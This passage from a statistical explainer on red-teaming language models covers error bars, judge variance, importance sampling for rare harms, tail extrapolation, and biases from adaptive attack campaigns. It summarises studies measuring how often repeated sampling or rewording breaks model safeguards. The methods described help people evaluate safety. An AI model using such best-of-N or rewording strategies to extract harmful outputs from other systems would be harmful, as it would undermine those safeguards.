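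*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this correction from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. This is a design effect of 9.3, so the test's 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which translates each maths question into several languages, much as a red team rewords a template, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one.

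Whether a shared template matters also depends on what is being estimated. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If a red team wants to know only how the system responds to its own 20 templates, the choice of templates adds no error. In the example, the correct variance of the mean would then be half the ordinary figure instead of three times it. Most safety claims concern templates that the team did not try, so they need the larger variance.

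### For ES, only the excess counts

In large samples, the error of the plug-in ES is roughly the error in the sample mean of max(X − q, 0), divided by alpha, where q is the quantile. The design effect for ES therefore depends on the correlation of these excesses within a cluster, which can be quite different from the correlation of the scores.

Suppose two systems have the same distribution of scores, with 49% of outputs scoring 0, 49% scoring 4 and 2% scoring 10, so the 5% ES is 6.4 for both. In the first system, half the templates normally produce 0s and half produce 4s, but any output has a 2% chance of accidentally scoring 10. In the second, one template in 50 is weak and always produces 10s, while the rest produce 0s and 4s at random. A team tries 20 templates five times each.

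| | Accidents | Weak templates |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Design effect for the mean | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Correlation of the excess over 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Design effect for ES | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage of the ordinary 95% bootstrap interval for ES | 87% | 27% |

A team that checked only the correlation of the scores would worry about the wrong system.

Miller's clustered standard error works for ES if excesses replace scores. For each template, the team subtracts the overall average excess from each of the template's excesses and adds up the differences. It then squares each template's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by alpha × n. Suppose the 100 attempts from earlier sections came from 20 templates with five attempts each. If the five worst attempts came from five different templates, the standard error of the 5% ES is 1.5, close to the ordinary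 1.6. If all five came from one template, it is 3.1.

Miller recommends averaging repeated answers to each question before computing the standard error of the mean across questions. Doing this would badly distort an estimate of ES, because a template that produced one 10 and four 0s would enter the tail calculation as a 2.

### Redrawing whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap draws 20 templates at random from the original 20, with replacement, and keeps all the attempts that belong to each. McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, worked out the variance that this and other schemes give for a mean. With 20 templates of five attempts and a correlation of 0.5, McCullagh's formulas imply:

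| What the bootstrap redraws | Average bootstrap variance, as a share of the true variance |
|---|---|
| Whole templates | 95% |
| Templates, then attempts within each | 108% |
| Single attempts, ignoring templates | 32% |
| Attempts within the original templates only | 13% |

Resampling templates and then attempts within each template counts some of the within-template variation twice, even though it seems to match most closely how the sample arose. Resampling only whole templates is simpler, and its variance estimate is off by a factor of only (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of templates.

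However, the cluster bootstrap needs many clusters. According to *GYROval* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, the usual minimum is about 50, and with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal 5% error rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Those figures apply to standard errors for averages. A tail estimate has even fewer useful clusters because most templates contribute nothing to the tail.

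If the five worst of the 100 attempts came from one template, 36% of cluster resamples omit that template and have an ES of at most 4, so the lower limit of the 95% interval falls from 4.4 to 4 or less. The upper limit stays at 9.2. For the system with weak templates, resampling whole templates raises coverage only from 27% to 33%. In 67% of samples none of the 20 templates is weak, so every score is 0 or 4 and no resample can reach the true ES of 6.4. Using 100 different templates, with one attempt each, would give 87% coverage with the ordinary bootstrap.

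Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered standard errors gave poor coverage in small samples of right-or-wrong answers. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model with clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. However, the simulated data came from that same model, an advantage it may not have with red-team data. A model with a single correlation for all clusters would also fit weak templates badly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that such a model only approximates the variance when the correlation differs between clusters, whereas Miller's formula takes it directly from the data.

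Redrawing clusters also assumes that they are interchangeable. Templates written for different topics, such as weapons and fraud, differ by design. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) warns that simple bootstraps of cluster averages can be invalid in such cases, even when a variance formula still works.

### Sequences and fading dependence

Some attempts form a sequence, such as the turns of a conversation or one attacker's work over a day. If nearby attempts are related but the relation fades with distance, a block bootstrap can preserve it. For a sample of 100 attempts, it might draw blocks of ten consecutive attempts and join ten of these blocks to make a new sample. The blocks must be long enough to contain most of the dependence, and there must be enough of them to show how much they vary. These aims conflict in a sample of 100, which has only ten separate blocks of that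 length.

Belomestny and Krätschmer extend their limit theorem for coherent measures to such sequences. The error of the plug-in estimate shrinks at the same rate as before and has the same kind of limit. Only the variances and covariances change, because they now include the relations between attempts at every distance. For ES the variance is multiplied by

1 + 2 × (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

where r₁ is the correlation between the excesses of neighbouring attempts, r₂ that between attempts two places apart, and so on. If the correlation halves with each step, starting at 0.5, the factor is 3, the same as for the 20 templates.

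The theorem requires the dependence to fade at least exponentially and the sequence to be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour is the same throughout. The condition that excludes a pure rating scale still applies. Bartl and Eckstein also treat one form of weak dependence.

Dependence between red-team attempts need not fade as they get further apart in the sequence. Suppose a team works through its 20 templates in order and then starts again. Two attempts with the same template are then at least 20 places apart but as closely related as neighbours would be. A block of ten consecutive attempts never contains both, so the block bootstrap misses the relation. Sorting the attempts by template solves this, with each template's attempts forming one block, or cluster. Turns within a conversation often violate the stationarity that the block bootstrap assumes, because attackers tend to build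 up to the harmful request. It is safer to resample whole conversations, or to treat each conversation as one attempt and score its worst turn, though the second option changes the quantity being estimated.

### One judge is one cluster

When one judge scores every attempt, the whole sample is a single cluster, and no bootstrap can detect from those scores the correlation that the judge's leniency creates between them. If that correlation is only 0.1, the design effect for 100 attempts is 10.9, so the sample is equivalent to about nine independent attempts. A sample of 1,000 attempts is still equivalent to fewer than ten.

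More data can therefore make the ordinary interval less reliable, because the interval shrinks around an estimate that still contains the same judge error. In data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, Messing (2026) found that the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items grew (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

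Messing also split the variance of an average safety rating into its sources, using three model judges' ratings of 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Variation between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and the wording of the judging prompt by itself contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of responses were clearly safe, and the variance came mainly from the other 6%, which would also dominate a tail estimate. In this study and one of political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

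Studies differ on how much of the judge variance is chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), noise within questions made up 44.7% of the variance when a judge scored the same answers repeatedly. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces that part. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores from different judges spread two to four times as widely as repeated scores from one judge. Reducing the spread between judges requires more judges.

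Randomness in the tested model's outputs is a separate source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* found that, in comparisons of two models on the same questions, this randomness usually caused more noise than the choice of questions, so sampling repeated outputs was worthwhile. For a single system with weak templates, adding new templates helps far more than repeating outputs.

Using several judges need not take more judge calls than using one. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the outputs and differences in their average scores cancel, though any leniency they all share remains. With five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with a single randomly chosen judge and 20% with rotation.

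Rotation works less well for ES than for the mean. Suppose one judge scores two points too high, another scores two points too low, and each scores a random half of the attempts. The mean is still correct, but most of the scores in the tail come from the judge that scores too high. For outputs distributed like the 100 attempts, the 5% ES is then 7.8 instead of 7.2 (ignoring the upper and lower limits of the scale). Computing ES separately for each judge and averaging the two values removes this error, though each estimate uses half as many attempts.

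### When every prompt meets every judge

If every judge scores every output, each score belongs to two clusters, one for its prompt and one for its judge. Statisticians call this a crossed design. With R prompts and C judges, and one output per prompt, the variance of the mean score is

(C × prompt variance + R × judge variance + residual variance) / (R × C)

The variances that Zhu and colleagues estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply a standard error of 0.34 for 20 prompts and five judges, if the judges are treated as a sample of all possible judges. Resampling the 100 scores individually gives a standard error of about 0.12.

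Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, recommends resampling prompts and judges separately and keeping the score for each resampled prompt-judge pair. In the example this gives a standard error of about 0.33. With more judges, the standard error would be slightly too large, because the method counts the residual noise three times, once each through the prompt averages, the judge averages and the individual scores. This matters little when prompts and judges have large effects, but when they have none, the estimated variance in a large table is three times too big.

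McCullagh proved that when attempts share prompts and judges, no resampling scheme can get the variance exactly right if it chooses what to redraw without using the scores. An accurate formula for the variance adds the variation between prompt averages to the variation between judge averages, then subtracts the residual noise, which the sum counts twice. The result is negative in some samples. McCullagh showed that every consistent estimate of the same general form must sometimes be negative, which is impossible for a bootstrap variance.

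The difficulty is smaller in large tables where prompts and judges clearly affect the scores, because the residual noise becomes negligible. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that Owen's method is valid in the limit for smooth functions of the score distribution, which should include ES when the distribution has no gap at the 95% level. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) adds that this guarantee can fail if the scores are independent. Menzel's *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions* offers a bootstrap that adapts to the strength of the dependence, but it also proves that no method is uniformly reliable, so at any sample size some pattern of dependence makes the approximation poor. A team that also varies its attackers has a third factor to resample. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) covers this case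 for the variance of a mean.

All these results assume many prompts and many judges. A red team usually has two or three judges, and resampling so few gives almost no information about how other judges would score the outputs. The team would do better to resample only the prompts, compute a separate interval from each judge's scores, and report all the intervals.

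## Can a sample say anything about harms rarer than those it contains?

If a system scores 10 on one output in 200, about 61% of samples of 100 attempts will contain no 10 at all. The plug-in estimate from such a sample assigns zero probability to a 10, and every bootstrap interval is built on the same assumption. To learn about harms this rare, a team can make harm more frequent during testing and then correct for the increase, or it can assume that a pattern in the observed results continues beyond them.

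Some questions don't require estimating harms rarer than those in the sample. On a severity scale from 0 to 10, outputs with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 can add at most 10 × 0.0001/0.05, or 0.02, to the 5% ES. Such rare outputs matter more when the tail fraction is much smaller, when severity has no ceiling, or when a system handles so many queries that they occur daily. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a system that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, would produce one harmful output a day on average.

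Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs by counting them directly takes a very large sample. According to *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025), estimating a probability p to within 10% with 95% confidence takes roughly 480/p attempts. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is 4.8 million attempts.

### Oversampling harm and correcting for it

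Suppose 2% of the prompts a system will receive are risky. A red team tosses a coin to decide whether each prompt it sends will be risky, and happens to send 50 risky prompts and 50 others.

| Kind of prompt | Share in the target | Share when sampling | Weight | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | Ten 10s, twenty 5s, twenty 0s |
| Ordinary | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | Ten 2s, forty 0s |

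The importance weight of an attempt is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that the team sampled from. If these probabilities are p(x) and g(x), the weight is w(x) = p(x)/g(x). For any quantity h(x), such as a severity score, the average of w(x)h(x) over the team's sampling distribution is

Σ g(x) × [p(x)/g(x)] × h(x) = Σ p(x)h(x)

which is the average of h under the target distribution. The g(x) cancels, so the team may sample however it likes, provided that it gives a positive probability to everything harmful that can happen under the target. It also has to know both probabilities, which becomes harder when attackers change their sampling as they learn.

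The weights also give an estimate of the whole distribution. The estimated share of outputs scoring above s is the total weight of the attempts that scored above s, divided by n. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the weighted distribution function at s. In the example, the ten 10s have a total weight of 0.4, so an estimated 0.4% of outputs score 10.

To find the 5% ES, the team starts from the worst score and works down until it has collected a total weight of 0.05 × 100, or 5. The 10s supply 0.4 of this, the 5s supply 0.8 and the 2s supply the remaining 3.8:

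ES = (0.4 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 3.8 × 2)/5 = 3.12

Without the weights, the five worst scores would all be 10s and the estimate would be 10.

*Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (2009) proves central limit theorems for weighted estimates of quantiles and ES. In this example, the weighted estimate has a large-sample standard error of about 0.20. If the team had sampled 100 prompts from the target distribution, the standard error would have been 1.14, and 67% of those samples would have contained no 10. The team would need about 3,250 prompts sampled this way to match the weighted estimate's precision.

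The correction depends on the accuracy of the 2% figure. If risky prompts make up 4% of the target, the same scores give an ES of 4.24, and the standard error does not reflect the mistake.

### When a few weights dominate

A common check on weighted samples is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size is n when all weights are equal. If 99 attempts have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, it is about 4. The heavy attempt then has about half the total weight, so if it also has the highest score, it makes up the entire worst 5%. The ES estimate is then just its score, which depends entirely on one judge's decision about one output.

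The effective sample size can also be misleading, because it ignores the scores. In the example with risky prompts it is only 52, although the sample estimates ES about as precisely as thousands of ordinary attempts would. The large weights belong to ordinary prompts, whose scores never exceed the 95% quantile of 2. For ES, it is more useful to multiply each attempt's weight by its excess over the quantile and check whether a few of these products make up most of the total.

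No check of this kind can detect an attempt with a large weight if the sample missed it. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the target but only 1 in 10,000 under the sampling distribution, so its weight is 10. About 95% of samples of 500 contain no such output, and their weights may show no sign of a problem. When the output appears once, its estimated probability is 2%, twenty times the true figure. The estimate is right on average, but it is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

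The ideal sampling distribution makes harmful outputs common. For a probability of harm, it draws each harmful output in proportion to its target probability. For ES, it draws each output in proportion to its target probability times its excess over the quantile, so an output scoring 10 is drawn more often than an equally likely one scoring 5. Nobody can sample from this distribution exactly without already knowing the quantity being estimated, but a team can try to approximate it.

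### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to language model outputs. They first measured how often rare harm goes unnoticed, using 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. They counted a query as broken if at least one output received a judge score of 0.75 or more. The table compares 10,000 random samples per query with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next piece of text and so gives a single answer.

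| Model | Queries broken, greedy decoding | Queries broken, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, the judge may have wrongly flagged some of these outputs as harmful. Even so, sampling one answer per query clearly misses most of the queries that can produce a harmful answer.

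To estimate each query's probability of harm with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues drew outputs from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. An output's importance weight is the ratio of its probabilities under the two versions, both of which they could calculate. The weights are harder to control for long outputs because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the output's tokens. If each of 300 tokens is 2% more likely under one version, the weight is about 380. They therefore kept the altered version close to the original and chose its settings to reduce the variance of the estimates.

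The weighted estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some were estimates of probabilities near 1 in 10,000, made from 500 samples. With 500 samples, plain sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding even one output that rare.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the rarest harms. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, 10,000 plain samples will contain none 37% of the time, and the comparison excluded queries for which plain sampling found none. Some estimates are also far too low for plain sampling to check. For one query, Phi-4's estimated probability of harm was 5 in a trillion. That estimate may be correct, or the altered model may have missed the kind of harmful answer that the original would give.

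The wording of a query often mattered more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of the query above raised the estimate for Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Plain sampling supported this pattern on a subset of 100 queries, with 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each wording. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original queries, compared with 61% of the rewordings with the highest estimates. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk across a population of prompts.

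The study estimates the probability of harm, not its severity. Its cutoff treats a score of 0.75 the same as a score of 1, and a score of 0.5 the same as a refusal. A team that kept the graded scores could compute a weighted ES from the same outputs. However, an altered model tuned to produce any harm above a cutoff may produce too few of the worst outputs. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside red teams usually lack, but they can still oversample risky prompts.

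Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of a model, but they extrapolate from it instead of weighting its outputs. They blend it with the original model in varying proportions, measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original. The test was to identify requests that the small model Qwen 3 4B refused in 100 attempts but answered at least once in 100,000. Their method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer outputs, and it beat importance sampling. However, the importance sampling drew directly from the less safe version, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The test also measured how well the method ranks requests, not whether its probabilities are accurate.

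### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They use each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful answer can still have a measurable elicitation probability, so a test with no failures contains some information about future failures.

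Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n, −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor. They motivate this assumption with extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, and fit the power law to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

For example, suppose Q(100) is 1 in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The forecast is therefore about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

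Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models, using generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50), compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. A few very large errors must have raised the average, because 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so they overestimated the probability more often than they underestimated it.

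Most of these tests measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, because this takes little compute, but a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

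The forecasts come without intervals, and they depend on ten queries that would differ in another test set. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, in which case a forecast could be far too low even if the curve fits well.

### Forecasting repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying the same harmful request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for predicting how many requests will eventually succeed. In SABER, each request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b.

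If attempts at a request are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

share of requests still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−a)

where C depends on a and b. The parameter a describes how many requests have a θ close to zero. These are the requests that hold out longest, so a smaller a means slower growth in the success rate. SABER estimates a from n attempts at each request and then applies

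share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^a

If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the forecast after 1,000 attempts is 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 20%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000. The average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true θ, was off by 12.04 points on average. It sets θ to zero for every request on which all 100 attempts failed, so its predictions were too low in all but one combination, where both methods predicted the correct 100%. SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve, and its worst was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%.

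This is good accuracy for a tenfold extrapolation, but the model has a weakness in longer ones. A Beta distribution gives no request a θ of exactly zero, so SABER predicts that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that allows a share of unbreakable requests. The data can barely distinguish these from very resistant ones, because 100 attempts at a request with a θ of 1 in 10,000 will all fail 99% of the time.

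Feng and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that allows for error in the estimate of a but treats the observed share of unbroken requests as exact. If the 159 requests are treated as a sample from a wider population, an observed share of 40% has a standard error of nearly four percentage points, so the interval will often be too narrow. Their main experiments test the predictions but not the coverage of the intervals.

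### Extrapolating severity

All these forecasts concern whether harm happens. That may be enough on a scale that ends at 10, because a team that knows how often a 10 occurs has nothing worse to predict. When harm has no upper limit, as with money lost, the next severe output may be much worse than any seen so far.

The usual model for this is the generalised Pareto distribution. For many distributions, the excess over a threshold u comes closer to this form as u rises:

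P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. With ξ above 0, the tail is heavy and falls like a power of y. With ξ equal to 0, it falls exponentially. With ξ below 0, it ends at a finite maximum.

Suppose a share z of outputs exceeds u, and the tail fraction alpha is no larger than z. The quantile q at level 1 − alpha is then

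q = u + (σ/ξ) × [(z/alpha)^ξ − 1]

For ξ = 0, this becomes u + σ × ln(z/alpha). The average excess over q is (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ), and adding q gives

ES = (q + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

This is valid only for ξ below 1. At 1 or above, the tail is so heavy that its average is infinite.

This example shows how much depends on the shape of the tail. It treats the severity scores of the 100 attempts as losses in thousands of dollars, with no upper limit. Five of them exceed a threshold of 4, by 3.2 on average. The table shows four generalised Pareto tails with that average excess, so all four have a 5% ES of 7.2.

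| Shape ξ | Scale σ | 5% ES | 0.1% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 4.16 | 7.2 | 14.6 |
| 0 | 3.20 | 7.2 | 19.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.24 | 7.2 | 31.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.28 | 7.2 | 57.6 |

The standard error of an estimated shape ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. With k = 5 and a shape near 0, the standard error is about 0.45, though the formula is unreliable with so few scores. Five scores are therefore too few to distinguish a 0.1% ES of 15 from one of 58.

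Even with enough data, the model may not be worth using. Ahn and colleagues analysed the best case for it, in which losses follow a heavy-tailed generalised Pareto distribution exactly. A widely used fitting method still needed more data than simple counting to estimate tail probabilities of about one in a million or larger with the same accuracy. This result doesn't help a team with too few attempts to count anything, but it is a reason not to expect a fitted curve to make up for too few attempts. The downward bias described in *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* also affects ES values computed from fitted generalised Pareto curves.

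### Three false findings about tail shape

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) asked whether the tail's shape reveals differences between language models that the mean and the 10% ES miss. Each of four models, ranging from about 3 to 12 billion parameters, completed 30,000 prompts from a toxicity benchmark, and the classifier Detoxify scored the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. The study did not use red teaming, but the statistical problem is the same.

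Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five checks that any pair of models had to pass:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal, with the whole bootstrap interval for the difference inside a small tolerance.
2. Their 10% ES values are practically equal by the same kind of test.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto model for either.
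5. Each estimated shape changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

A pair that passed also had to have shape estimates that differed by more than 0.10 and confidence intervals that didn't overlap. No pair met all these conditions, but three results could easily have been mistaken for discoveries.

The first came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, in which Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with and without random noise added to its inputs. The estimated shapes were 0.97 with noise and 0.69 without, an apparent difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. The pilot had only 100 scores above the threshold in each condition, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. The pilot passed the goodness-of-fit test, but this shows only that a generalised Pareto curve could describe each set of 100 scores, not that the scores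 determined the curve's shape.

The second false finding came from the scores being capped at 1. With the threshold set at the top 5% of scores, the estimated shapes ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, which suggests extremely heavy tails. But a shape of 1.21 would mean an infinite average, which is impossible for capped scores. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the tail model for three of the four language models. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, many scores were bunched just below 1, and raising the threshold to the top 1% changed the estimated shape from 1.21 to −1.01.

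Zhou removed the cap by converting each score s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. At the top 1%, the shapes then ranged from −0.18 to about 0, which indicates light tails on this scale, and all four fits passed. For small scores the logit is almost the logarithm of the score, and taking logarithms can turn a heavy tail into a light one, so the shape partly depends on the scale. The ES of the logits also differs from the ES of the original scores, so a team that fits the tail on the logit scale has to convert the fit back to scores before averaging.

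Zhou compared all pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%, and the third result appeared only at the top 3%. There, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals didn't overlap, and they passed the first four checks. No pair qualified at the other four thresholds. The finding failed the fifth check because Qwen's estimated shape changed too much with the threshold.

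Zhou concludes that shape added nothing useful in this setting, but the evidence for that is weak. In the final comparison, at the top 1%, only one of the six pairs had means and ES values similar enough to test this, and its shapes differed by 0.095, just below the required 0.10. The top 1% of 30,000 prompts is also only 300 scores, fewer than Zhou's third check requires. The study gives stronger evidence that false findings arise easily than it does about whether real differences exist. A second scoring method, based on how improbable another model found each completion, was inconclusive because the generalised Pareto model failed the goodness-of-fit test for every language model.

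Zhou also gives a formula for the number of scores needed above the threshold. The difference between two estimated shapes has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/k), which is √2 times that of a single shape. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a true difference D with 80% probability, D must be at least 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Solving for k gives

k ≥ 2 × 2.8² × (1 + ξ)² / D²

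Detecting a difference of 0.10 between shape parameters near 0 takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each system, which means 31,400 prompts per system if 5% of scores exceed it. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many. Zhou's own rule is stricter than this test, and in simulations with about 1,500 scores above the threshold, it detected a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. It reached 80% detection only for differences of about 0.15.

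With five scores above the threshold in each sample, as in the 100 attempts, the formula gives a detectable difference of about 1.8, far larger than the whole range of shapes in the table above. A team with so few scores shouldn't present a single fitted shape as a finding. If it needs a 0.1% ES, it can choose several plausible shapes before seeing the scores and report the ES for each, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the assumed shape.

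## What goes wrong when attackers learn from earlier attempts?

Attackers who learn keep changing the probabilities that importance weights depend on, usually without recording them. They adapt in three ways, often within the same campaign:

- They favour types of attack that have already worked.
- They refine one attempt into the next, for example by rewording a prompt that almost succeeded.
- They stop once they have found something severe.

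These are all sensible ways to look for weaknesses, but the resulting scores no longer come from a population that anyone fixed in advance.

### A tail that depends on the search

When attackers favor whatever worked earlier, luck in the first attempts can change which population the sample resembles. Suppose attack type A scores 10 on 4% of outputs and 0 on the rest, while type B always scores 0. A team makes 25 attempts with each type, then spends 50 more on the type with the higher average, or splits them evenly if the averages are equal. In 64% of campaigns, type A scores at least one 10 in its first 25 attempts and ends up with 75 of the 100 attempts. A population with that mix of attacks has a 5% ES of 6. In the other 36%, the split stays even, and the corresponding population has a 5% ES of 4. Neither mix necessarily matches how people will use the system.

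When attackers refine their attempts, tail severity depends on the length of the campaign. If each refinement raises the chance of scoring 10 by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 0.1%, the average chance is about 2.55% over 50 attempts and 5.05% over 100. The 5% ES therefore nearly doubles, from 5.1 to 10, even though the attacker and the system are the same.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons. In the comparison of 89% with 31%, the weaker attack refined a string of characters over 500 steps for each prompt, but only the final version counted. They suggest that a fairer test would have taken the best result from 392 of the intermediate versions, to match the stronger attack's 392 tries.

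Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repeated attempts succeed without any refinement. They sent 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and the judge counted at least one success for 83% of the prompts. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best method reached 88% on this model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues add that such mismatches are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the team has logged its attempts in great detail.

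### Stopping at the first harm

Suppose each attempt is harmful with probability 1%, independently of the others, and the team stops at its first harmful output. If this takes N attempts, the team has seen one harm in N and estimates the rate as 1/N. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, work out the average of this estimate for a true rate p:

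average of 1/N = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

At p = 1%, the average estimate is 4.65%, more than four times the true rate. Very short campaigns cause most of the excess. One campaign in a hundred finds harm on its first attempt and gives an estimate of 100%, which adds one percentage point to the average. Campaigns that end within ten attempts contribute 2.86 of the 4.65 points. The median campaign takes 69 attempts and gives an estimate of 1.4%.

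ES has the same problem. If harmful outputs score 10 and all others score 0, the true 5% ES is 2, but the plug-in estimate averages 4.2. Even if every team gives up after 100 attempts, the estimate averages 3.8. Without that limit, the percentile interval still contains the true value in about 94% of campaigns, but only because its lower limit is almost always 0.

The bias disappears if many teams pool their results and divide the total number of harms by the total number of attempts. Each campaign contains one harm and takes 100 attempts on average, so this ratio approaches 1%. Shin and colleagues prove a general version, in which the expected sum of the scores equals the true mean times the expected number of attempts. A single team can avoid the bias by continuing until its second harm and leaving out the last attempt, which is always harmful because the team stops there. The harm rate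 among the remaining attempts then equals the true rate on average.

Reporting only the highest of several estimates also overstates severity. If ten attack types are equally severe and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is about 1.5 standard errors too high on average.

### Favouring what worked

Favouring successful attacks has the opposite effect on the estimate for a given attack type. Statisticians study this effect with the multi-armed bandit, a model in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. For a red team, the options are attack types and the reward is a harmful output.

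Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that the sample mean of every option is too low on average if the player's choices meet two conditions. The player must be more likely to choose an option when its sample mean is higher, and the results of an option the player doesn't choose must not affect the choice between the others. The only exception is an option whose number of trials doesn't depend on its own results.

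The bias arises because early results affect how many more attempts each attack type gets. If an attack type's first outputs are unusually severe by chance, it gets more attempts, which bring its average back towards the true value, but if they are unusually mild, it gets fewer and its average stays too low.

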